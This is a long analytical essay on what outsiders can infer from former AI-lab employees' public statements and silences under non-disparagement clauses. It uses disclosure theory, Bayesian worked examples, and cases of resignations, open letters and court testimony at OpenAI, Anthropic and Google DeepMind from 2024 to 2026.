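Moving to a rival company can make criticism more or less likely. A new salary and new equity make losing the old equity easier to bear. People who move may also have a commercial motive to criticise their former employer, and their new one may welcome it. Until June 2024, OpenAI excluded people who had joined competitors from its official share sales, so they could not lose that access by speaking. But researchers often move between the same few companies. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and Tomek Korbak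 had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Those who may want their old job back have a reason to stay polite.

Former employees who keep their shares have a motive to praise the company, or at least not to harm it. Coxon raised this when he told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned OpenAI equity, but a warning that AI could kill everyone would hardly help OpenAI's valuation either. Current employees have the same motive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of staff threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer listed their equity, potentially worth millions of dollars, as one reason, though they may also have thought the board was wrong.

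In the example of 100 leavers, suppose that owning shares raised the proportion of contented leavers who spoke from 10% to 20%. With the silence clause in force, outsiders would hear from ten contented leavers and 3.7 critics, so critics would be 27% of the voices instead of 43%. But a financial interest does not determine what someone will say. Jacob Hilton disclosed his interest in OpenAI and, in the same discussion, called its use of the exit agreements "highly inappropriate".

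### The stories that reporters choose

Former employees who speak out do not all get the same attention. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views when Mills interviewed him. Neel Nanda made his mild criticism of Anthropic in forum comments, which far fewer people would have seen. Reporters prefer dramatic stories, and readers are more likely to share them. Marinescu and colleagues cite several studies which found that people share emotionally charged information more than other information.

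This selection could matter as much as the contracts do. Suppose the press covers 60% of the grave critics who speak and 10% of the mild ones. Without a silence clause, readers would hear from an average of 5.4 grave critics and 0.7 mild ones, so 89% of the critics they heard from would be grave. The clause alone raised the grave share to 81%, and the clause and selective coverage together would raise it to 96%.

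These coverage rates are invented, but they suggest that even if companies dropped every non-disparagement and confidentiality clause, newspaper readers would still get a distorted picture. Someone who wants to know what most former employees think should look for less dramatic accounts in forum comments, personal blogs and long interviews.

Joint statements can also bring in people who would not speak alone. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a 2026 petition that asked the US government to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company cannot easily punish 394 people, so each signer faced a much smaller risk than a lone critic would. The petition also made a request to the government rather than an accusation against OpenAI, which lowered the risk further. It is better evidence of how widely staff shared a concern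 than a handful of resignations would be, although it provides less information about what any of them had seen.

### Is a critic who pays a price more credible?

An obvious objection to treating this as a problem is that silence clauses may filter out idle complaints and leave the witnesses most worth hearing. This could happen if the only critics who speak are those willing to risk large sums, because people rarely give up that much money to say things they don't believe.

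The objection is right about sincerity, because it is much harder to argue that someone is criticising a company for money if they turned down $1 million to stay free to do so. They could still be motivated by fame, revenge or a book deal, but they would have to value these very highly.

Sincere people can be wrong, however, and giving up money for a belief does not improve the evidence for it. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His decision to leave two months before his equity vested is good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but it does not show that Anthropic had cut corners, which he did not claim. To judge his prediction, outsiders would have to examine his reasoning and look for signs of rushed work.

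A sacrifice also gives outsiders little evidence about a particular statement if the person made the sacrifice before deciding what to say. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement before he knew what he would want to say, so his refusal was not evidence for the specific criticisms he made later. Those need separate support from documents, other witnesses or their fit with the known facts.

A former employee's willingness to make a sacrifice to speak publicly doesn't show that their view is typical. Someone who believes that AI may soon kill everyone will place a very high value on warning people, however careful their employer is. People with this belief will therefore be overrepresented among public critics of every AI company. They may be sincere and right, but outsiders can't tell from their statements how many of their former colleagues agree.

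Conversely, a witness who gains from speaking may still be reliable. Dyck and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007) that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. A court can check a claim of fraud against invoices and bank records, so the informant's motive matters less. For the same reason, the OpenAI contracts that Vox published would have been just as convincing from a source who had lost nothing.

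After Kokotajlo refused to sign, simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work give money to people who turned down such agreements. Another user in the thread thought funding legal action against OpenAI might be more effective. If former employees could count on compensation, they would lose less money by refusing, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of sincerity. But people with milder concerns could also afford to refuse, so the critics outsiders heard from would be more typical of critics overall.

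## What can be inferred when a former employee says nothing

Most people who leave an AI company never comment on it in public. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that before May 2024, outsiders could easily mistake the silence of OpenAI's former staff for a lack of serious criticism, because the exit agreement was itself secret. Economists have a theory of what to infer from silence, though they developed it for sellers.

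### Why buyers distrust a silent seller

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the theory with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing or be vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so, because buyers pay most for a full box. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by labelling it. The same reasoning applies to 98, and so on down. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument. Only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers assume that every unlabelled box is empty. Vague labels don't help either, because buyers who are promised "at least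 six apples" expect exactly six, knowing that a seller with seven would have promised seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers adopt "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

This works only if buyers know that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom noted that buyers in his model could check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore what happens when they can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied that case for company managers with private information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price. In Dye's model, a manager only sometimes has such information, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial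 Markets Lecture 8*, calls "probabilistic information endowment". Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has none, so a manager with a bad forecast can keep quiet without investors assuming the worst.

Suppose that half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples, and that a box is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 100. Sellers who have counted more than about 41 apples will label their boxes, and the others will keep quiet. About 71% of boxes then have no label. This includes the 50% that nobody counted, which hold 50 apples on average. The sellers of the other 21% are hiding a low count, and those boxes hold about 21 on average. Buyers therefore expect about 41 apples in an unlabelled box, and a seller with five gets the price of 41. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* similarly finds that if a seller's quality tests are sometimes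 inconclusive, the seller always withholds some information.

If readers don't know whether a silence clause binds a former employee, they can't tell whether the employee is silent because of the contract or because the employee has nothing to report.

### How a witness differs from a seller

If speaking had no downside for a former employee, their silence would suggest that they had no grave concern, because people with such concerns often want others to hear them. A seller's silence instead suggests bad news, because sellers volunteer good news and hide bad news.

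A former employee is also under less pressure to speak than a seller. Sellers lose money as long as buyers suspect them, but a former employee loses nothing when strangers misjudge the company, and may lose equity, a lawsuit or a career by correcting them. The claims are also harder to check than a seller's count of apples, because outsiders can seldom verify that a safety review was inadequate, especially if a confidentiality agreement covers the evidence. *Silence is Safest* examines cases where speakers don't know what their audience wants to hear. A researcher who reports that a company delayed a model for months over safety might impress a regulator but put off a future employer.

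Grossman's argument applies better to the company than to the former employee. A company knows what its exit papers contain and could easily publish a blank copy, and people who had signed one could tell whether the copy was accurate. If a company refuses a direct request for one, outsiders have some reason to think the terms are unflattering. They can conclude much less if nobody has asked.

### How much silence should change an estimate

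An outsider can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to estimate how much a former employee's silence reveals. Suppose that 30% of former employees have a serious concern about safety, that 60% of those would voice it if they were free to, and, for simplicity, that everyone else says nothing.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 former employees, 300 have a grave concern. If all 1,000 are free to speak, 180 of the 300 speak up and 120 stay silent, as do the 700 who have no such concern. So 120 of the 820 silent people, or about 15%, have a grave concern. Learning that someone has stayed silent therefore roughly halves the probability that they have a grave concern, which was 30% for the whole group.

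Suppose 300 of 1,000 former employees are worried, and a clause that binds everyone cuts the share of worried people who speak from 60% to 10%. Only 30 of them then speak, and 270 stay silent. Learning that a former employee has stayed silent lowers the probability that they are worried from 30% to about 28%, so the silence is almost no evidence.

| Who is bound | Worried people who speak | Worried people who stay silent | All silent people | Chance that a silent person is worried |
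|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 180 | 120 | 820 | 15% |
| Everybody | 30 | 270 | 970 | 28% |
| Half, and outsiders don't know which half | 105 | 195 | 895 | 22% |

If a share *p* of former employees is worried and a share *s* of the worried speak, the chance that a silent former employee is worried is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

The speaking rate, *s*, depends on more than the contract. An engineer whom no reporter has called might have only a 5% chance of voicing a concern even with no clause, so their silence lowers the probability only to 29%. A safety evaluator whom a parliamentary committee asks for a frank opinion might have a 90% chance of voicing one, and their silence would lower the probability to 4%. Before drawing any conclusion from silence, it helps to ask whether the person ever had an occasion to speak.

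The result also depends on how often people without concerns speak. If 10% of them publicly praised the company, and a clause meant that only 10% of those with concerns spoke, both groups would be silent equally often. Silence would then be no evidence either way, and the probability that a former employee had concerns would stay at 30%.

### The separate damage from a secrecy clause

If outsiders know who has signed a non-disparagement clause, they can use 15% for a silent person who is free to speak and 28% for one who is bound. A secrecy-of-terms clause hides which figure applies, so they have to use 22% for everyone, which is correct on average but makes them too suspicious of people who are free to speak and not suspicious enough of people who aren't.

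Even the 22% estimate requires knowing that about half of leavers are bound. Someone who has never heard of the clause will use 15% for everybody. Most outsiders hadn't heard of OpenAI's clause before May 2024. If every leaver had signed it, those outsiders would have underestimated the chance of a hidden concern by almost half.

Secrecy about whether former employees are bound by an agreement matters more when several of them witnessed the same event. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a company skipped a safety test it had promised, and that five former employees would know. Each would report it with a probability of 60% if free to speak and 10% if bound, whatever the others did. If none has spoken, outsiders should lower their estimate to about 0.4% if all five are free, but only to about 20% if all five are bound. If outsiders know only that either all five are bound or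 none is, and think these equally likely, their estimate should be about 11%, which is far from the estimate they would reach in either case if they knew about the contracts.

These figures probably overstate how reassuring it is when former employees who are free to speak say nothing. Each may be waiting for someone else to go first, or several may have taken the same lawyer's advice, so silence from five of them is weaker evidence than five independent silences would be.

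### William Saunders's "no comment"

In 2024, before Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreement, Saunders announced on the forum LessWrong that he had resigned from OpenAI on February 15 after three years on its alignment team. His post, under the name William S in *William S's Shortform*, described his research but gave no reason for leaving.

A reader asked Saunders what had prompted him to post this now, and he replied, "No comment." Another reader asked him to confirm or deny that he had signed an NDA when he left, adding that a "no comment" or no response would probably mean yes. The thread shows no reply from him to that question, so his "no comment" answered only the first question, about the timing of his post.

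A user called gwern went further and thought it "safe to infer" that OpenAI had an NDA that signers were not allowed to mention, because former employees had repeatedly gone quiet when asked whether they had signed one. Piper's article soon confirmed that the NDA existed.

This inference worked because it was close to Grossman's case. Anyone who had signed nothing could easily have said so in one sentence. Suppose gwern had started with a 50% chance that the secret agreement existed, and that non-signers would answer the question half the time and signers never would. One silence would raise the chance to 67%, and four would raise it to 94%. But the more confident gwern became that former staff were bound, the less he could learn from their silence about what they thought of OpenAI.

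Another reader of the thread suggested that there might be nothing interesting to leak, and that Saunders and others had left over ordinary office politics. Gwern disagreed, saying that an episode from Sam Altman's earlier career had stayed secret for five years. A third reader guessed that there were many subtle problems, easier to notice than to explain, rather than a single damning fact. If so, even releasing former employees from every contract might not have produced a revelation.

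Another reader pointed to the lack of reassurance. If nothing was wrong, a former employee could have written that they had seen nothing alarming, which would have comforted many people and helped OpenAI. A non-disparagement clause does not forbid reassurance, so the lack of it can be evidence even when everyone is bound. Suppose 300 of 1,000 bound former employees have a grave concern and say nothing, while 60% of the other 700 would offer reassurance when asked directly. Then 300 worried people and 280 others stay silent, and the chance that a silent person is worried rises from 30% to 52%.

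That is a large effect, but it depends on how many contented people would answer strangers on a forum. If only 10% would, the figure is 32%. Some would refuse because they weren't sure what their confidentiality agreement allowed, and a careful lawyer would probably tell them to say nothing.

Saunders's later Senate testimony showed that he had concerns despite his silence on the forum. But people remember his "no comment" partly because he went on to speak, so his case doesn't show that others who gave no explanation had similar worries.

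### Saying that one is free to speak

Cullen O'Keefe, who left a policy job at OpenAI for the Institute for Law and AI, announced that he was under no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI. The announcement contains no opinion about the company, but if half of leavers are bound, it lets listeners use the 15% figure rather than 22% whenever he does not criticise OpenAI.

The unravelling argument also applies to contracts, so such announcements can reveal something about people who don't make them. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, someone pointed out that if Bob and Joe say OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

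How much we can infer from Alice's silence depends on how many people who are free to speak say so. Suppose half of 1,000 leavers are bound. If 90% of the free ones announce it, 500 of the 550 silent leavers are bound, or 91%. If only 5% do, the figure is 51%, barely above the original half, and we can infer almost nothing from Alice's silence. The 2024 evidence looks much more like the second case, since most of the people OpenAI released seem to have had ordinary reasons not to announce it, so it would have been a serious error to treat everyone who didn't comment as gagged.

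What can be inferred from an announcement also depends on its wording. One commenter gave an unusually complete account, writing that they had never been under any non-disparagement agreement, had left OpenAI before any equity vested, and still had a time-limited duty not to recruit people from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Another wrote that they had never "to my knowledge" been in such an agreement with OpenAI, which is honest but leaves room for a forgotten clause. O'Keefe's announcement covered only non-disparagement, not confidentiality. Announcements should also be dated, because they become outdated if the person later signs a settlement.

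A company could also try to defeat the practice with a future exit agreement that requires signers to announce that they are free to speak. As one commenter noted, a warrant canary relies on the US government having much less power to compel speech than to forbid it, but a private contract can require people to say things. The commenter found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to volunteer a lie, and a company that tried would draw attention to the clause.

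Public criticism can suggest that a former employee is free to speak, but it doesn't prove it. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute posted criticism during OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, and a former colleague thought this showed that he was willing to disparage the company. Someone replied that Irving might still be bound and be saying only as much as he thought he could get away with. Irving had never signed the agreement, but the reply was reasonable because nobody could have known that from his posts alone.

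### What ten speakers reveal about two hundred leavers

The percentages so far depend on invented speaking rates, and nobody knows the real ones. An answer that doesn't rely on these rates is possible, but it is much vaguer.

Suppose 200 people have left a company, ten have spoken about it in public, and eight of the ten are critical. Critics make up 80% of those who spoke, but without further assumptions, they could make up anywhere from 4% to 99% of all 200. The low figure assumes that all 190 silent people are content, which leaves eight critics. The high figure assumes that all 190 are critical, which makes 198.

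The gap of 95 percentage points between the two figures is the share of leavers who have not spoken. Another ten public statements would narrow it by only five points, whatever they contained, so waiting for more people to come forward is a slow way to learn what leavers think.

A full list of leavers is the first thing a researcher would need, because without it even the figure of 200 is a guess.

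Knowing each person's contract status would make some assumptions easier to defend, though it would not narrow the range by itself. Suppose that 80 of the 200 leavers are known to be free of the clause, and that six of the eight public critics are among them. If at least one in five free critics speaks up, there are at most 30 critics among the 80, or 38%. If signing the clause had nothing to do with a person's opinions, the same ceiling applies to the people who are bound, and the range for all 200 shrinks to between 4% and 38%. The assumption about signing is reasonable if everyone hired before a certain date had to sign, but doubtful if people could refuse, because those who refuse are probably more critical.

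Confidential interviews with a random sample would help most. Suppose a researcher draws 50 names from the list, all 50 agree to talk, and 15 are critical. The best estimate for all leavers is then 30%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. These interviews would be much better evidence than the ten public statements, because the researcher chose people at random instead of waiting for volunteers.

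Refusals would bring back part of the original problem. If only 30 of the 50 agreed to talk and nine were critical, the share of critics in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, before allowing for sampling error. People bound by a non-disparagement clause would have good reason to refuse, since criticising the company to a researcher could breach it. To reduce refusals, the company could waive the clause for the study, or a government agency could run the interviews, since even OpenAI's old agreement let signers talk to agencies.

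Beth Barnes of METR favoured a method that could make the silence of current employees more informative. She credited it to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A company would mark certain public statements as open to challenge. Employees could then anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the company would display beside the statement. Barnes thought it would suit, for example, a promise to pause development at a given level of capability until a particular safeguard was ready.

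If employees trusted the anonymity, they would risk little by objecting, and a statement that nobody had challenged would deserve more confidence. But they would have to believe that the company could not trace an objection and would not delete it, so an outside organisation would probably have to run the system. Even then, the lack of an objection would mean little if only three people at the company knew whether the statement was true, because an objector would be easy to identify.

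## Public and sworn testimony about AI labs from 2024 to 2026

If the selection argument is right, people whose departures went badly or cost them money should be overrepresented among the former employees the public hears from. Between 2024 and 2026, enough people left AI companies and spoke about it to check this prediction against real cases. During the same period, several others had to answer questions under oath in a lawsuit, including some who had praised their employer when they left.

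### Twelve people who spoke under their own names

The table lists people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind between April 2024 and October 2026 and spoke publicly under their own names about the company's conduct or their departure. Many more people meet that description. The selection favours well-documented cases and deliberately includes two dismissals, some friendly departures and one person who defended the company. It is not a representative sample, so its proportions can't be generalised to everyone who left.

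| Person and role | How they left | Non-disparagement clause | Known cost | Facts or judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI safety researcher | Dismissed, April 2024 | By his account, refused the exit papers | Equity he put at nearly $1 million | Facts about his dismissal; forecasts about AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI governance researcher | Resigned, April 2024 | Refused the exit papers | Risked about $1.7 million, which he probably kept | Mostly judgements |
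| Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team | Resigned, May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Judgements, and the fact that his team had run short of computing power |
| John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | Resigned, August 2024, to join Anthropic | Unknown | None known | Judgement in OpenAI's favour |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI adviser on readiness for AGI | Resigned, October 2024 | OpenAI had promised to drop its standard clause; his own terms unknown | None known | Judgements |
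| Steven Adler, OpenAI safety researcher | Resigned, late 2024 | As for Brundage | None known | Judgements at first; later put his name to factual claims in a court brief |
| Ryan Beiermeister, head of OpenAI's product policy team | Dismissed, January 2026 | Unknown | Her job | Denial of OpenAI's accusation |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, senior member of OpenAI's robotics team | Resigned, March 2026 | As for Brundage | None known | Judgement |
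| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind research scientist | Resigned, June 2026 | Unknown | Was unemployed when he published | Both, in detail |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Resigned, September 2026 | Unknown | Unvested equity, lost by leaving | Judgements, and a report of what colleagues believed |
| David Robinson, lead writer of OpenAI's launch safety reports | Resigned, by October 2026 | As for Brundage | None known | Judgements, supported by a public incident |
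| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind engineer | Resigned, October 2026 | Signed for life at hiring and disregarded it | Risk of a lawsuit | Both |

"None known" doesn't mean that speaking was free, since few people publish their finances.

Both dismissals are disputed. Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI fired him for showing outside researchers a document he had cleared of sensitive material, and that he had earlier warned the board about weak security. OpenAI said his warnings did not lead to his dismissal. Beiermeister, whom OpenAI accused of sex discrimination, had told colleagues that she opposed the company's plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT. OpenAI denies any connection between her opposition and her dismissal, and she called its accusation "absolutely false", Futurism reported. She hardly volunteered her statement, because she was responding to an accusation that a newspaper was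 about to print.

The resignations drew milder replies. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. When Robinson resigned, OpenAI said that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's broader argument in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing along with the systems' capabilities. His example was the breach of Hugging Face's systems, which was already public. He presumably can't describe the 12 safety reviews he wrote up in much more detail than the published reports do, but readers can check a public incident for themselves.

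### What counts as a bad ending

OpenAI dismissed two of the twelve, and the other ten resigned. All of those ten except Schulman, Brundage and Adler resigned because they objected to something their company was doing. If those seven resignations also count as bad endings, the total rises from two to nine.

The looser definition makes the claim almost automatically true. People who resign in protest usually want others to know why, while people who leave for a better salary have little to announce. This difference would exist even if no company had ever used a non-disparagement clause.

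Most of the known losses came from leaving rather than from speaking. Coxon, for example, lost unvested Anthropic shares. Turner had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and he notes in his essay on leaving that people who move between leading labs usually collect a huge bonus. These losses are evidence of conviction, but no silence clause caused them. Only Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Liguori are known to have taken a financial or legal risk to be free to speak.

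Employees give up less money by resigning after long service. Mills observed that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested.

The dates support the selection argument better than the totals do. Three of the twelve left OpenAI before it began to withdraw its exit agreement on May 23, 2024. Two of them had refused to sign it, and what the third, Leike, signed is not publicly known. William Saunders, who had left that February, was still answering "no comment". An unusually high share of the people who criticised OpenAI by name that spring had therefore refused its terms, as one would expect if the clause was keeping others quiet. The OpenAI critics who left later, such as Brundage and Robinson, are not known to have refused any terms. However, the pattern is based on only a handful of people,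 and the later critics also had more alarming events to talk about.

### Critics who left on good terms, and a co-founder who defended OpenAI

Brundage is the clearest example of a friendly critic. When he resigned from OpenAI after six years, he wrote that neither it nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision. The following March he publicly accused the company of rewriting the history of its cautious release of GPT-2, an early language model. He praised his former colleagues and criticised the company within a few months, with no sign that he and OpenAI had fallen out.

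Kalinowski's exit was also civil. *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported that she stepped down on "principle" over OpenAI's partnership with the Pentagon, while expressing respect for Altman and the team. OpenAI maintained that its agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. She objected that the company had not deliberated enough, which outsiders cannot easily check.

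Schulman defended OpenAI when he left (Fortune, 2024). He wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in it. Less than three months earlier, Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Both men moved to Anthropic, so neither loyalty to a new employer nor a wish to return to OpenAI easily explains the difference. They may have seen different things, since Schulman took on responsibility for alignment work after Leike left, when OpenAI had good reason to support that work generously. Schulman was also a co-founder who probably still had a large stake in the company.

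Someone who had read only Leike's statement would have thought that OpenAI severely under-resourced its safety researchers. Schulman's statement gave the opposite impression, but it was much less widely reported.

Some departures have several plausible explanations. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In August 2026, four months after Google signed its Pentagon deal, he left to found a start-up with three senior colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner, who had criticised Dean for staying, praised him for leaving but conceded that no public information linked his exit to the deal. Dean may have left in protest and chosen not to criticise Google publicly, or he may have just wanted to start a company.

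### What Turner told and what he kept back

Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* contains far more non-public detail than most resignation statements. He sent Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an answer. He learned of the Pentagon deal from a chat group at 11:45 one night, and he says Google never announced it to staff.

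Turner had also criticised the deal before he left. Fortune (2026) quoted a post he wrote while still an employee, saying he had spent two months trying to prevent it. His essay therefore can't be the revenge of someone who objected only after leaving.

But even Turner left things out. He refused to describe a lunch with Dean, and he would not reproduce a petition that about 250 colleagues had signed, because he had told them it was not public. During his campaign he did not talk to reporters, even off the record. This restraint seems to have come from promises to colleagues and a wish to treat them fairly, not from fear of a contract. Former employees with milder complaints probably feel these obligations at least as strongly.

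Google views the deal differently and says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner thinks such oversight means little once the model runs on a classified network that Google can't see. This is an informed guess based on how classified systems usually work, unlike his account of the unanswered proposal.

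### When serving employees agreed with Coxon

Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also reported that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone, which those people could confirm or deny.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's statement stressed its safeguards, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

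People with jobs and equity to lose publicly supported Coxon, which counts against the idea that only those with little at stake will speak. But they mostly endorsed his alarm about the technology, not his charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and added that it was "trying its best". Amodei had his own reasons to agree about the danger, since he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. A warning that AI may kill everyone can be compatible with a company's public position, which is seldom true of an allegation that a particular manager skipped a particular test.

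Public attention was even more uneven than the supply of critics. Paddo reports that Coxon's post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who backed Coxon. The Wall Street Journal also helped by publishing an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before he posted.

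### The thirteen signatures of June 2024

Most of the twelve spoke alone. The largest early joint statement was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. Five of the signatories still worked at an AI company, and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, was the only one of those five who gave his name.

Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed the letter gave their names, and none of the four current employees did. If the five named signatories had been a random choice from the eleven, all five would have been former employees only about one time in 22. That figure is a rough guide, because the signatories coordinated the letter and so did not choose independently, but employment does seem to have affected who gave their name. Fear of the exit agreement is a poor explanation for the current employees' caution, because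 they had not left and OpenAI had already promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles. The fourth and most far-reaching would protect people who published confidential information about risks. Employees could go public until their company had set up an adequate anonymous channel to its board, regulators and an independent expert body. After that, they would have to use the channel first.

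| What the letter asked for | What companies had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to drop their standard clauses shortly before the letter; Google changed its UK contracts only for new hires, in 2026 |
| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | OpenAI offers anonymous internal reporting, and California now requires large developers to do so, but neither gives an independent body a formal role |
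| Freedom to raise concerns with the public while protecting trade secrets | OpenAI's policy protects reports to authorities but, outside Europe, not to the press |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels fail | OpenAI still treats leaks to the media as misconduct |

OpenAI's immediate reply conceded little. In Fox Business's *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*, the company said it agreed with the signatories about the need for government involvement. It could also point to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, but both existed before the letter, and The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee. The letter's first request has had the most success, probably because the press had already made non-disparagement clauses embarrassing and dropping them revealed no secrets. Companies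 have done little about the fourth, which would reduce their control over confidential information.

### The former employees' brief of 2025

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to consider their amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief is a document in which people outside a case offer the court their views. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. In the brief, the former employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain.

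The twelve people who joined the brief volunteered, so it has the same selection problem as a resignation post. But they had to submit their statements to a judge through a lawyer, in a case where OpenAI could answer. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a signed declaration, partly because he believed Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic. The published contracts do not prove what Altman knew, so they are not enough to show that he lied.

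The judge refused to accept the brief because she was deciding questions of law at that stage and found that its factual assertions did not help her with them. As a result, no lawyer cross-examined the twelve on what they had written. Factual assertions are the kind of evidence the public most needs from insiders, but a trial can admit them only through witnesses.

Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) lists the brief's signatories, four of whom (Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had also signed the *Right to Warn* letter. The two documents carry 19 named signatures from 15 people. Fortune reported that Hilton, Kokotajlo, Adler and Gretchen Krueger signed another open letter less than two weeks after the brief. Counting protests therefore overstates how many insiders have spoken. The repeated signatures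 show that these people stood by their views for almost a year, but they add few new observations.

### What three witnesses said in public and under oath

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The trial provided a check that voluntary statements cannot, because summoned witnesses cannot simply decline to comment and can be prosecuted for perjury if they lie. Contracts also matter less in court. Even OpenAI's old exit agreement let signers obey court orders.

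| Witness | In public | Under oath |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist and board member | Said in 2023 that he regretted his part in removing Altman; on leaving in 2024, said he was confident that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, would build safe AGI | Confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying"; said he had spent about a year considering Altman's removal |
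| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | Described a strong and productive partnership with Altman in March 2024; thanked him when she left that September | Said Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review, and had undermined her |
| Helen Toner, former board member | Said in a 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information from the board and lied to it | Described a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight |

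The gap between public statements and later testimony is widest for Sutskever. Anyone who had seen only his friendly farewell in 2024 would have thought he left contented. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had compiled a 52-page document about Altman and testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. According to Kelsey Piper, he also had a mutual non-disparagement clause, a type OpenAI had excluded when it released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations.

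His two positions don't quite contradict each other. He said in court that he had supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). His farewell may also have been sincere, if he thought OpenAI had improved or simply wanted to be gracious. But it was poor evidence of what he had thought of Altman a few months earlier.

When lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a 2025 pretrial deposition, he also acknowledged that he had taken several of his memo's claims from Murati and had not checked them with the people involved. He would have had little reason to volunteer this to a sympathetic interviewer. Readers who treated his memo and Murati's complaints as independent sources would have counted some of the same observations twice.

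Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety. She testified by video that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The Wall Street Journal had published a very similar story in 2025 without naming its source, so her testimony added a named, sworn witness to an incident that had already been reported.

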